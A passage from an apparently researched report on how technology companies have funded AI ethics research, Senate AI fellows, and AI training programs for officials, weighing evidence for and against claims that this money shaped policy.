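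Lyons told a reporter in October 2020 that the Partnership had also produced no research on AI's role in concentrating power in technology companies (*VentureBeat*, "Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change"). A week earlier, the House antitrust subcommittee had concluded that four of the Partnership's founding members, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, were monopolies. The Partnership did have a project on sharing AI's economic gains more equally, a related subject but one much less threatening to those companies.

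### Company principles, institutes and a short-lived council

The companies also ran their own ethics projects, most of which began in 2018, a bad year for their reputations. The press revealed that year that Google had worked on military drone software, Amazon had sold facial recognition to police, and Microsoft had a contract with US immigration authorities. Also that year, Microsoft published ethical principles that began with "fairness", Google published "responsible practices", and Facebook and IBM each announced software to detect bias.

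Universities received some of the money. In January 2019 Facebook gave $7.5 million for an AI ethics center in Munich. Two months later Amazon co-sponsored a $20 million program on "fairness in AI" with the National Science Foundation, a government agency. Microsoft had given Data & Society its first funding, and Microsoft, Google and DeepMind paid for part of the AI Now Institute's work. Google, Facebook and Microsoft also sponsored the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Another sponsor was the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, which got most of its money from the tech investors Pierre Omidyar and Reid Hoffman.

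Google canceled its outside ethics council in April 2019, soon after creating it, following a backlash over its appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Critics objected to her views on transgender people.

### The charge of "ethics washing"

By 2019, some academics were accusing the industry of ethics washing, or using talk of ethics to appear active and delay real regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger urged universities to take the debate "out of the hands of the industry" (Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019)).

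Rodrigo Ochigame made a more detailed case in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, a member of the Partnership. The argument begins with what a government can do about a controversial technology:

1. Pass no law, and let companies follow voluntary principles.
2. Pass a moderate law that requires technical adjustments, such as tests for bias, and does not hurt profits much.
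3. Restrict the technology severely or ban it.

Companies tend to accept voluntary principles and moderate laws but oppose bans. Ochigame argued that talk of "ethical AI" helps them do this. If the problem with facial recognition is that it misidentifies Black people more often, a company can fix the software and keep selling it. But a more accurate product could make it easier for police to track everyone who attends a protest.

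The facial recognition bills of 2019 fit this pattern. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed strict bans that year. Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that would require adjustments such as bias tests, most notably in Washington state. Ochigame added that large firms may prefer a mild law to no law, because they can afford the staff to comply with it. This argument is close to Stigler's original theory of regulatory capture.

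The bills show what Microsoft wanted, but not that its spending on ethics helped achieve it. Microsoft would presumably have opposed bans even without sponsoring conferences.

Ochigame had some evidence connecting Microsoft's interests to research on algorithmic fairness. Cynthia Dwork, who led a 2012 Microsoft paper that arguably founded the field, told Ochigame that she had long worried about discriminatory advertising. She also said Microsoft managers had encouraged the work because the company was building a new advertising system and would profit from a service "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame thought Dwork's motives were honest, but Microsoft could influence the field just by encouraging a researcher whose interests suited the company.

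Industry-backed research also reached at least one official document. In November 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended a set of AI ethics principles. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the board, and its members included executives from Google, Microsoft and Facebook. The board cited the ethics research groups at Google, Microsoft and IBM but avoided "fairness", a term they favored, because the military wants an unfair advantage over its enemies.

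The Media Lab's director, Joichi Ito, complained privately to a hedge fund billionaire that people in the Partnership "water down stuff we try to say" about algorithms that don't work well. In a private meeting in January 2019, Ito and Suleyman discussed how promoting AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing", although both said they had started with better intentions. Neither answered Ochigame's requests for comment.

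Ochigame had urged the Media Lab to quit the Partnership and had volunteered for a group that wants to abolish prisons, and so was not a neutral observer. The quoted messages are still hard to dismiss. They suggest that people inside the Partnership thought it was failing, but not that its founders had planned for it to fail.

### Jailing algorithms and facial recognition

Ochigame's main example from inside the Partnership concerned S.B. 10, a California measure that would end cash bail and expand the use of algorithms that score the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to help write a statement about it for the state's Judicial Council. The staff wrote, "We believe there is room to impact this legislation." The effort may not have met the legal definition of lobbying, but it is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the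 founders' promise.

Ochigame and three colleagues wanted the Partnership to oppose the algorithms altogether. The algorithms learn from arrest and conviction records, which partly reflect where police patrol and whom they stop, so better software can't determine from them what people actually did. One colleague complained that the Partnership's draft presented bias as a technical problem to "be solved with better data sets".

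The Partnership on AI's April 2019 report on these tools was tougher than this complaint suggests. Its summary described "serious shortcomings" and set out ten "largely unfulfilled" requirements for courts to address before using the tools any further. Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Firms Come Out Against Police Use of AI Algorithms* (2019) treated the report as outright opposition.

That headline went too far in the other direction. Partnership on AI's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), presented the ten requirements as minimum standards for "responsible deployment". Eckersley recalled in *Peter Eckersley's homepage* that the group agreed on the requirements but not on whether it would ever be right to use such systems. A court that took the report seriously would probably have had to stop using its current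 tool. It could also have looked for a better one, which is what Ochigame feared.

The founding companies had little to lose by criticizing these tools. Ochigame pointed out that none of the major firms in the Partnership sold them, while Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon all operated in the much larger facial recognition market. If companies' interests limited what the Partnership could say, it would likely have criticized facial recognition more cautiously than these tools.

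In 2020 the Partnership on AI published a guide that explained facial recognition to officials and ordinary readers, but it took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. That October, the digital rights organization Access Now resigned after about a year as a member.

Access Now gave three main reasons in its resignation letter. Civil society groups had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. Membership had not changed the companies' attitude or led them to consult such groups systematically. Members also disagreed so radically that the Partnership's publications were of little use to Access Now, which wanted human rights assessments and "red lines", including a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance.

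Lyons replied that changing industry practice takes time and that the Partnership had been running programs for only two years. She told VentureBeat that companies had already made "incremental choices" because of their membership, citing Facebook and Microsoft joining a deepfake detection challenge. She also cited work on fairness and transparency but declined to name the companies that took part, so outsiders could not check whether that work had changed anything. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact.

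The Partnership published ten requirements for algorithms used in jailing decisions even though its members disagreed about the use of these algorithms, so disagreement can't fully explain its silence on facial recognition. It could have written a similar list for that technology. The contrast supports Ochigame's theory, but it is only one pair of cases and has another possible explanation. Members such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were campaigning for bans on facial recognition, and they may not have wanted a list of conditions that implied it could be acceptable.

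### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. In 1954, as evidence linked smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies bought a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to put people's health above every other consideration, and they created a council to fund independent research. By 1986, the council had provided more than $130 million in support for research that produced nearly 2,600 papers.

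Much of this science was good, but most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people choosing the projects, who were often lawyers, turned down proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. The council could mislead the public without faking results, because it controlled which questions got funded. Abdalla and Abdalla suspected that money for AI ethics might work similarly, favoring mathematical definitions of fairness over questions about surveillance or power.

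"The Grey Hoodie Project" measured how common industry funding was among computer science research faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. It recorded whether each professor had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies.

| Faculty group | Total | Funding known | Had company funding | Share of those known | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
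| All computer science | 267 | 149 | 77 | 52% | 29% |
| Working on AI | 135 | 83 | 48 | 58% | 36% |
| At least one AI ethics paper since 2015 | 49 | 33 | 19 | 58% | 39% |

Abdalla and Abdalla concluded that 58% of AI ethics faculty look to these companies for money. This figure represents 19 people and leaves out 16 whose websites gave too little information. Depending on those 16, the true share could be from 39% to 71%.

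In the table, professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have had company funding than AI professors in general. The companies seem to have funded AI research of all kinds, including work by people who also wrote about ethics. That is still a conflict of interest, but it doesn't look much like the tobacco council, which screened projects for inconvenient conclusions.

By a broader count, 32 of the 33 ethics professors with known histories had some financial tie to these companies, compared with 125 of 148 in computer science as a whole. This count includes student fellowships and every past job, so an internship 15 years ago counts as much as a current grant.

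Abdalla and Abdalla found 17 position papers in *Nature* and *Science* about AI's effects on society, and ten had at least one author with a past or present tie to the companies. They also found that all but one of the ethics workshops held from 2015 to 2019 at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, had an organizer with a current or recent company affiliation. The exception was about financial services and featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

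These counts don't show whether funded researchers reached friendlier conclusions than unfunded ones. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that their four universities are unusually rich and that they can't prove the companies intended any influence. In the tobacco case, that proof came from documents released in lawsuits. They also admit they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes. Their account of the Partnership relies on Ochigame's article, so it doesn't independently support Ochigame's account. They write that nonprofit members realized no nonprofit had any power there, but their source is one Media Lab researcher's email.

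Universities' finances may explain much of academics' interest in AI ethics, without any plan by the companies. In *Economies of Virtue*, Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) argue that cuts in public funding push academics toward topics that attract grants, as AI ethics easily did. They include themselves, since their own critical book about money in AI ethics began with a grant of 9,000 Australian dollars, which they sought partly because their universities expected them to bring in funding.

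### What the money did not prevent

The AI Now Institute's work is evidence against the claim that companies bought the field's silence. Google and Microsoft had supported the institute's first event and paid for some of its later work, and they employed its two founders. Yet *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) called for "stringent regulation" of facial recognition and for communities to have the right to reject it. The report also called for companies to give up trade secrecy when they sold AI to governments, and to protect employees who organized or blew the whistle.

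They also presented much of the ethics-washing argument a year before Ochigame did. They wrote that ethical codes had little measurable effect on how companies built software unless someone enforced them, and that mathematical formulas for fairness could "paper over deeper problems". Company money did not stop this research. It may have influenced which other projects got funding, but nobody has a list of the studies that companies declined to fund.

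The city bans also count against the strongest version of Ochigame's claim, because they show that the ethics initiatives did not keep bans off the agenda. Four cities chose bans, the most restrictive option, in 2019, when corporate talk about fairness was common. The ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation led or supported campaigns for bans in cities, states and Congress while they belonged to the Partnership. In June 2020, during large protests in the United States, Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to police.

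The initiatives could still have made bans rarer. Four cities are a small part of the country, and a state law of the kind Microsoft wanted would cover far more people. Testing this would require comparing places where officials relied on industry-backed experts with similar places where they didn't, and none of these critics attempted that.

An Access Now staff member sat on the European Union's expert group on AI, which wrote the voluntary "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI". When Access Now joined the Partnership on AI, it wrote that such principles "can only be a first step" and that binding safeguards had to follow. The European Commission proposed a binding law, the AI Act, in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024.

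The guidelines therefore did not replace legislation, although they may have delayed it. The Act goes well beyond voluntary principles by banning a few uses of AI and restricting police use of live facial recognition in public places. For most other systems, it sets requirements according to how risky the use is. Access Now had rejected this "risk-based" approach in its resignation letter because it wanted governments to rule out more uses from the start.

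## What happened when AI companies helped pay for Senate advisers?

In 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped pay for AI advisers in the Senate, which brought them closer to lawmakers than ethics research had. The companies gave money to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the scientific society that publishes *Science*. AAAS then sent six AI fellows to Senate offices for a year as a "rapid response" cohort.

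Nobody disputes the payments or the placements, but critics and defenders disagree about whether the arrangement was proper. It is much harder to find out whether the arrangement changed which AI risks senators cared about.

### From a dinner to six Senate offices

Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI, suggested the program to AAAS's chief executive, Sudip Parikh, at a dinner in July 2023. Within weeks AAAS decided to place six AI experts in Congress that year. Asia Business Daily reported these details in *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, its summary of a Politico investigation.

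Mundie told Politico that the initiative was personal and that he had never discussed it with any company he worked for. He did tell friends about it, but said they decided on their own to support it. He also gave a small amount. Even if this is all true, Mundie had ties to two of the eventual sponsors and would not have needed instructions to know who might pay.

AAAS hired quickly. Kiri Wagstaff, who had worked on machine learning and Mars rovers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, interviewed with a panel on August 15, received an offer on August 18 and flew to Washington on August 30, according to Wagstaff's *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (2026). All six fellows had Senate posts by September 5, according to the law firm Akin's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023).

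| Fellow | Earlier work | Senate post |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthia Bailey | Stanford University | Office of Heinrich, Rounds or Wyden |
| Serena Booth | MIT doctorate, Google | Banking Committee, Democratic staff |
| Soribel Feliz | State Department, Meta, Microsoft | Office of Bill Cassidy, Republican of Louisiana |
| Eoghan Stafford | Centre for the Governance of AI | Office of Heinrich, Rounds or Wyden |
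| Rebecca Voglewede | National Institutes of Health | Office of Heinrich, Rounds or Wyden |
| Kiri Wagstaff | NASA, Oregon State University | Office of Mark Kelly, Democrat of Arizona |

Some of these offices were important for AI policy. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, were two of the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, according to Fortune. Asia Business Daily reported that a fellow also worked in Schumer's own office, but Akin did not list one there. Senators who are writing AI bills are the most likely to want an AI expert, so the list of offices is weak evidence that sponsors steered the placements, even though these offices would have suited a sponsor hoping for influence.

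### What the companies paid for

AAAS told Politico that the five companies supplied about 35% of the program's money. The rest came from science foundations, nonprofits and individual donors. The fellows' salaries came from these combined funds, so the companies seem to have paid about a third of each of the six fellows' salaries, rather than the full salaries of about two.

This funding arrangement was unusual for AAAS. Its regular science and technology fellowships place more than 250 people a year across all three branches of government and have a staff of 20 and an annual budget above $16 million, according to AAAS's *Who We Are*. The federal government and science foundations pay for most of that program. Google and OpenAI had never funded AAAS's technology fellowships, and AAAS's chief program officer acknowledged to Politico that no other AAAS program had a group of funders built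 around leading AI companies.

In a regular year, scientific societies also sponsor their own fellows. AGU, a society of earth and space scientists, sends its fellow to a two-week orientation that AAAS runs. The fellow then interviews with congressional offices, accepts an offer from one, and does the same work as permanent staff, which can include drafting major parts of bills.

Wagstaff counted 36 AAAS congressional fellows for about 90 openings. More than 230 people competed for six places when AAAS chose its AI fellows for 2025, according to Wood (2025). The two figures may come from different years, and the 90 openings were not all for AI specialists, but the figures suggest that money limits the number of fellows.

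Funders may have some influence even when they never see an application. By paying for six AI fellows, the companies and other donors made AI expertise more plentiful in the Senate than expertise in, say, water pollution. This is a mild form of agenda-setting. It probably mattered less in 2023 than it would have a few years earlier, because Schumer and his colleagues were already planning to legislate on AI.

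### How the firewall worked

AAAS's main defense was a funding firewall, a rule that donors may not choose the fellows or their placements. Its chief program officer told Politico that the companies could not influence either decision.

AAAS's *Applicant Agreements & Signature*, which applicants signed for the 2023 fellowships, lets fellows choose freely among the offices that make them an offer. They may not give special consideration to anyone who contributes to their pay, including AAAS itself, and they answer to the office where they work. Fellows who come from a company must resign before they start and can't take leave instead. That is stricter than the House rules, which let a company lend an employee and keep paying the salary.

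The agreement is weaker on less direct conflicts of interest. Applicants have to disclose anything that could bias their work, but AAAS may accept them anyway. At least two of the six had worked for a sponsor, Booth for Google and Feliz for Microsoft. The agreement also sets no waiting period before a fellow can take a job with a sponsor. Even with the firewall, a fellow who hoped to work at OpenAI the following year would have had a reason to treat the company leniently.

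A bigger difficulty is the Senate's rule that fellows may not work on issues related to their funder's interests. Whether the AI fellows complied depends on who counts as the funder. If it was AAAS, there was little to worry about, but if it was Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, nearly every AI bill was off limits and the fellows could not have done their job. Passing the money through a respected scientific society makes it easier to argue that AAAS was the funder, but the companies still had an interest in the bills.

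The selection process has also involved people from industry at least once since. Guenevere Chen, an engineering professor who became an AI fellow in 2025, told Wood that her interviewers included corporate chief technology officers and chief information officers, along with lawyers, scientists and former fellows. Wood did not name their companies. If any of them worked for a sponsor, the firewall was incomplete. Even if none did, the program was still asking technology executives who would make a good adviser to Congress.

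### The dispute over company money

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) told Politico that companies should never, in effect, be funding congressional staff. He saw a conflict of interest whenever someone works in an office that writes laws benefiting the companies or industries that pay their salary, even indirectly. POGO also places fellows in Congress, so Stretton was presumably objecting to the source of the money, not to fellowships in general.

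Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argued more broadly that technology companies have long used their unprecedented wealth to give themselves an advantage. AI Now had itself criticized Microsoft and Google while taking their money. A research institute can publish such criticism, but a Senate fellow gives advice in private, so outsiders can't check whether it has become more timid.

Google, IBM and OpenAI replied that they had contributed to help Congress understand and regulate the technology. Senate offices said they lacked the money and staff to do without such help, and that they put workers and consumers first. The shortage is real, but it doesn't answer Stretton's criticism, because an office that can't afford its own expert is also poorly equipped to notice when one whom companies help pay for has left something out.

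Stretton's objection doesn't require proof that any fellow did anything wrong. Conflict-of-interest rules exist because bias is hard to detect after the fact, and they apply to honest people too. Whether the companies got anything for their money is a separate question, and the best evidence on it is what the fellows have told audiences about their year.

### What the fellows worked on

Wagstaff analyzed AI bills for Senator Kelly, came up with ideas for new ones, and trained the office's staff to use AI. She met constituents, companies and federal agencies to hear what they wanted. Oregon State University reported that she was also helping Kelly, a former astronaut, with aviation and commercial space legislation because of her NASA background.

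An earlier version of her talk, *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025), listed nine AI topics that worried Congress: safety, bias, deception, copyright, liability, environmental impacts, national security, education and elections. Her 2026 list of AI's downsides added privacy, misinformation and finance. Most of these are present harms. "Safety" could cover anything from a faulty product to a catastrophe, and neither list includes loss of human control.

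Catastrophic risks did come up in the Senate that year. From September to December 2023, senators and their staff attended nine private "AI Insight Forums", each with more than 20 experts from companies, universities, unions, the military and elsewhere. Wagstaff described one as covering "risks and doomsday scenarios". Others dealt with innovation, jobs, civil rights, elections, privacy, copyright and national security. The Senate roadmap that followed included calls for research funding, worker training, case-by-case requirements for high-risk uses, and action on deception in elections.

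Wagstaff most clearly influenced legislation through the Consumers LEARN AI Act. She and her colleagues listed possible AI bills, and Kelly told them which ones he wanted, including one to teach the public what AI can and can't do. Wagstaff had written research papers but never a bill, and she started this one from scratch with help from the office's legislative staff.

She then had to find a Republican to lead the bill with Kelly, ideally one on the Commerce Committee. Some offices said no, one was focused on a different AI topic, and another asked whether the bill could cost nothing. Rounds eventually agreed, and he and Kelly introduced it on July 30, 2024. The bill would have had the Commerce Department write a national strategy on AI literacy and run a campaign in several languages, with advice on using AI in areas such as personal finance and health care. A House version followed in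 September.

Congress did not pass the original bill. In May 2025, Kelly, Rounds and two other senators introduced a new bill that combined it with a similar proposal. The new version kept a five-year public campaign but dropped the national strategy. It provided no money, so it came close to the no-cost bill the office had wanted.

This bill would appeal to an AI company because it would have the government teach people to be careful with AI products and would require nothing of the companies that make them. Critics of "ethics washing" might call it the kind of harmless measure that industry money produces.

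Wagstaff's own background is a more likely explanation. She has degrees in library science and computer science, and has since returned to Oregon State, where she advises the libraries on AI. She was also worried about a real problem. Her 2026 talk cited a count of 891 legal decisions that mention problems with generative AI, many involving cases the software had made up. The choice of bill seems to have come from the selection of this particular fellow and from Kelly's preferences, neither of which required a hint from Microsoft.

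Booth's experience at the Banking Committee fits the critics' theory less easily. In *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, the summary of a talk she prepared after leaving, Booth argued that the law already restricts AI more than people think. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires lenders to explain why they turned someone down for a loan or offered a worse rate. She thinks this effectively rules out using deep learning to help make the decision, because nobody can properly explain how such a system reached its answer.

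She also wanted to close gaps in the law. Many banks and lenders depend on technology companies for cloud computing and for AI models like ChatGPT. Five of the seven federal financial regulators can examine and regulate these suppliers, but the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which deals with mortgages, can't. Booth proposed giving it that power. She also proposed a new data protection agency, or a data protection bureau within the Federal Trade Commission, and stronger rights for consumers to contest decisions made with AI.

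Three of the five sponsors of Booth's fellowship program were OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Microsoft and Google, which sell cloud computing. Her proposals, which she made under her own name, would have given regulators more power over all three. This is good evidence that the fellowship did not teach her to go easy on the companies. It is weaker evidence about her advice during the fellowship, because a professor at Brown University can speak more freely than a committee aide, and her summary doesn't cover what the committee did with her ideas.

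### Did the money change senators' priorities?

Critics of the fellows Open Philanthropy was funding at the time feared that talk of far-off dangers would distract Congress from rules that would restrain tech companies now. The two AAAS fellows described spending their time on bias, loan decisions and consumer education, so they probably didn't distract Congress much in this way. But two fellows are a small sample, and both chose what to tell the public.

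Fellows might still avoid certain proposals without being asked to, or people in an office might feel more warmly toward companies that had done the office a favor. A talk about lessons learned wouldn't reveal either effect, and six offices are too few for a useful comparison with offices that had no fellow.

The comparison would be difficult even with more offices. Heinrich and Rounds also had fellows funded by Open Philanthropy, according to Fortune. If either senator's views on AI changed that year, the cause could have been the companies, the philanthropists, the Insight Forums or ChatGPT, which was released the previous November. The bill Rounds introduced with Kelly was about consumer education, so neither group of sponsors seems to have held all of his attention.

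Congress's record doesn't settle the question either. Wagstaff listed several laws from 2023 and 2024 that mention AI, on subjects like aerial refueling and air traffic control, and summed them up as "No AI regulation action". In February 2026 she still saw almost no federal AI regulation. Some of the sponsors may have been happy with that. But Congress had failed to pass a general privacy law for years before AAAS sent it any AI fellows, so one would have expected inaction anyway.

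### Later cohorts and later careers

AAAS kept the program going. For 2024–25 it recruited Dan Turner-Evans, a neuroscientist, who went to the Senate Appropriations subcommittee on energy and water. UC Santa Cruz (2024) reported that before he started, he was already concerned about AI's energy use, bias, its effect on jobs, deepfakes, and how little anyone understands about how models work.

In its *Nov-Dec 2024* newsletter, AAAS asked its former fellows what the next rapid response cohort should focus on. It chose AI again. Chen, who had experience protecting AI systems from cyberattacks, joined Senator Amy Klobuchar's office in September 2025. The program began as an emergency measure but now looks permanent. For 2026–27, AAAS renamed it the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI and let people apply through its normal process, according to Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open*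 (2025). AAAS also invited nominations of people working in industry.

It is unclear who pays for the program now. UC Santa Cruz, Wood and Vanderbilt University all described later cohorts without naming a funder. The five companies may have continued, or AAAS may have replaced them after the bad publicity. Stretton's objection is strongest if companies now regularly help pay for Senate staff.

At least four of the first fellows went on to work for a university or the government, so their careers don't suggest that the program was a route to jobs with its sponsors. Booth became a professor at Brown, and Bailey returned to Stanford, where she teaches computer science (Stanford University's *Cynthia Bailey*). Wagstaff went back to Oregon State and joined two AI policy groups, one for AI researchers and one for librarians, as she explains in *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Literacy Work*.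 Feliz, who had come from Microsoft and Meta, moved to an AI policy job at the Department of Homeland Security, according to Women Business Collaborative's *Soribel Feliz*.

### Fellows with a corporate sponsor

The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, a nonprofit that trains early-career policy staff, encourages contact between fellows and sponsors, while AAAS tries to keep them apart. The foundation's *Fellowship Program Overview* lists "developing a relationship with your corporate sponsor" as a benefit. Its congressional fellows spend six months in the office of a Congressional Black Caucus member and usually another six with a committee, on a salary of $60,000 to $70,000.

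To prevent favoritism, the foundation bars close relatives of people at its sponsors from applying. But it doesn't treat contact between the fellow and the sponsor as a problem. That contact may be one of the most valuable things the fellowship offers someone starting out in Washington without connections. It is also the kind of relationship that would be a concern under the theory of cultural capture.

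Priscilla Barbour, a former fellow on the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's page, directs federal and state affairs at the power company Vistra Energy. She credits the fellowship with giving her a strong background in energy and environmental issues. According to the foundation's *Meet Our Fellows*, a more recent fellow had interned at Meta's Oversight Board and been a Microsoft fellow before she arrived, and she hoped to advise technology startups afterward.

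These careers, unlike those of the AAAS cohort, show people moving between company-backed programs, Congress and business. They don't show that the fellows changed anyone's mind about AI. The foundation's fellowships cover many subjects, and a fellow sponsored by a technology company might have spent the year on housing. Even then, the sponsor would have gained a potentially useful contact in Congress.

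## What do company-funded courses, working groups and trips tell officials about AI?

Companies also pay to reach current officials by funding courses, working groups and study trips. These programs are easier to examine than a fellow's private advice to a senator because the organizers usually publish a syllabus, statement or agenda.

Three company-funded programs had quite different messages. A course for senior executives mostly taught them how to use AI in their agencies. A working group of state legislators focused on discrimination by AI systems. A trip for congressional aides was largely about American chips, data centers and robots. Catastrophic risks got little attention in any of the three.

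### A course for senior officials

The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains government leaders, runs the AI Government Leadership Program with support from Microsoft and Google.org. (It is not the Partnership on AI.) The course is free for federal employees at GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale, for members of the Senior Executive Service, who rank above them, and for state and local executives. Applicants don't need technical knowledge.

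Each cohort has 25 to 30 people and an executive coach. Over four months, participants attend six three-hour sessions, most with a guest speaker, and do a little reading or watch a video beforehand. Between some sessions, they can ask experts technical questions. They also take a problem from their own agency and produce a "roadmap for leading change via an AI solution".

The program's stated aims are to educate decision-makers on the opportunities around AI, highlight good ways to make the case for AI and develop it, and prepare leaders to bring AI into their strategies and equip their workforce. All three fit the adoption framing, and none mentions a risk.

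The titles of the fall 2026 sessions are somewhat more balanced:

| Session | Likely main subject, judging by the title |
|---|---|
| AI leadership fundamentals | Basic knowledge |
| Designing an AI strategy | Finding uses |
| Fostering an AI-ready culture | Finding uses |
| Establishing AI governance | Safe use |
| Responsibly leading AI | Safe use |
| The future of AI in government | Probably finding uses |

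By this rough count, six of the 18 hours are about using AI safely and six to nine are about using it more. No session appears to be about regulating the companies that make it. Titles are a crude guide to content, though. The governance session could include an hour on what to demand from a vendor, and a good strategy session would cover reasons not to use AI.

Leaving out regulation makes sense for most participants. Someone who runs a benefits office has to decide whether to buy a chatbot, and has no say in whether its maker needs a license. But the course is also open to senior people at agencies that investigate technology companies or write rules for them, who would have more use for a session on regulation.

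The project favors adoption more than the sessions do, because its premise is that the answer will be an AI solution. An official who concluded that people should keep doing the work would presumably have trouble finishing the assignment.

According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Partnership program helps leaders at all levels of government advance AI expertise*, more than 600 leaders have taken the course over 11 cycles since 2019, and the program has enabled "hundreds" of AI projects. A total that high would be unsurprising if every participant has to do a project. Some graduates built customer service chatbots or looked for fraudulent drug claims online, but others trained staff, set up working groups, or updated their agency's rules for overseeing and buying AI. One graduate, who leads AI strategy and governance in the technology office of the Internal Revenue Service, wrote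 policies for governing AI across the agency and created an advisory council.

The course seems to have produced a fair amount of caution as well as enthusiasm. The nonprofit also reports that an average of 90% of graduates believe it made them better leaders. This doesn't show whether they became better at judging when an AI system is safe to use, and people who have just finished a free course are likely to rate it favorably.

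### The Ford Foundation's version

The Ford Foundation, which sells no AI products, gave $600,000 to the same program in September 2020. According to the grant description, the program would train public sector leaders on the "risks, challenges, and opportunities" of using AI to deliver government services. The program's own aims did not mention risks.

The program's advertised aims were already about opportunities while Ford was funding it, so the dates don't support the conclusion that company money removed the risks from the course. Ford's grant ran until July 2022. The Partnership for Public Service's *AI Federal Leadership Program Fall 2021 Application* (2021) names Microsoft, Google and Ford together as partners and lists the same three aims that the program has in 2026.

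The two texts also had different readers. A foundation has to explain why a grant serves the public, while a recruiting page is meant to persuade busy executives to give up six mornings. Ford's "risks" were those of implementing AI in government, so even Ford did not ask for a course about controlling the industry. Still, the comparison shows that risk was an obvious thing to mention, and that whoever wrote the aims, in 2021 or since, chose to leave it out.

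### Google.org's training grants

Google.org has since put much larger sums into training. *Google.org announces $15 million in AI training grants for the government workforce* (Dahut, 2024) describes grants of $10 million to the Partnership for Public Service and $5 million to InnovateUS, which gives free AI training to public employees. Dahut runs Google's public sector division, which sells technology to governments, and announced the grants at the division's summit in October 2024. Google.org also gave $5 million to Apolitical, a learning platform for civil servants around the world, according to a news story on Nordot.

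| Recipient | Google.org grant | People already trained | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership for Public Service | $10 million | 550 senior leaders | A Center for Federal AI, due to open in spring 2025, for everyone "from interns to executives" |
| InnovateUS | $5 million | More than 40,000 | Over 100,000 state and local workers in more than 30 states |
| Apolitical | $5 million | 13,000, in a pilot | One million government workers in two years |

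The $10 million was about 17 times Ford's grant, but it was for a whole center, with internships and research as well as a leadership course. The other two grants are meant to reach many officials. If Apolitical reaches its target, Google.org will have spent $5 per official, and the comparable figure for InnovateUS is at most $50. Apolitical planned to use its grant for five new courses and for meetings and briefings with senior decision-makers, which would probably give a sponsor more influence than an online module.

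These programs do cover risks. Apolitical's training is meant to help public servants govern generative AI as well as use it. Murat Soncul, a British official who took part, came away excited but also "mindful and cautious about AI and its potential harms". Google describes all its government grants as support for "responsible AI". Public servants clearly need the training, since Apolitical's own data suggest that 60% of them already use generative AI at work and only 15% have had any training in it.

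In these programs, "responsible" mostly refers to how officials use AI, such as checking a chatbot's answers and keeping private records out of it. A course can teach these habits without ever covering whether the company that built the chatbot has behaved responsibly.

Google and Microsoft both sell AI to governments, so they would gain from a course that made officials more willing to buy it, even if every lesson were accurate. InnovateUS's curriculum also includes access to Google's own Career Certificates, so Google provides teaching as well as money. But trained buyers may be harder to mislead, and graduates who tightened their agency's purchasing rules could have cost a sponsor some sales.

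Nobody has tested these courses the way Ash and colleagues tested the judges' course. The leadership program lasts 18 hours, compared with two weeks for the judges, and the online modules are shorter still. But a short course can change an easy decision. A 45-minute session made Brazilian mayors more likely to send reminder letters, and trying out a chatbot is about as easy. If the courses have an effect, it is probably that government offices use more AI, with somewhat better rules for using it. This material is much less likely to change what officials think about regulating Google.

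### State legislators and algorithmic discrimination

The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group was much closer to lawmaking. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank that gets over 90% of its funding from the private sector, convened the group to help state legislators understand AI and coordinate their bills. By October 2024, it included more than 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states. Outside experts could join the open sessions, but only lawmakers and their staff could attend the closed ones.

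The Forum called itself a neutral facilitator and said that lawmakers set the agenda through a bipartisan steering committee. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, chaired the committee. Its other members included Robert Rodriguez, a Colorado Democrat, and Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican.

More than 60 state lawmakers agreed in an open letter, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that AI policy should rest on strong privacy laws, that people have a right to know when AI makes a "consequential decision" about their lives, and that humans should oversee systems that make important decisions or run critical infrastructure. They praised a 2024 Colorado law requiring developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care against discrimination, and promised draft model bills by January 2025.

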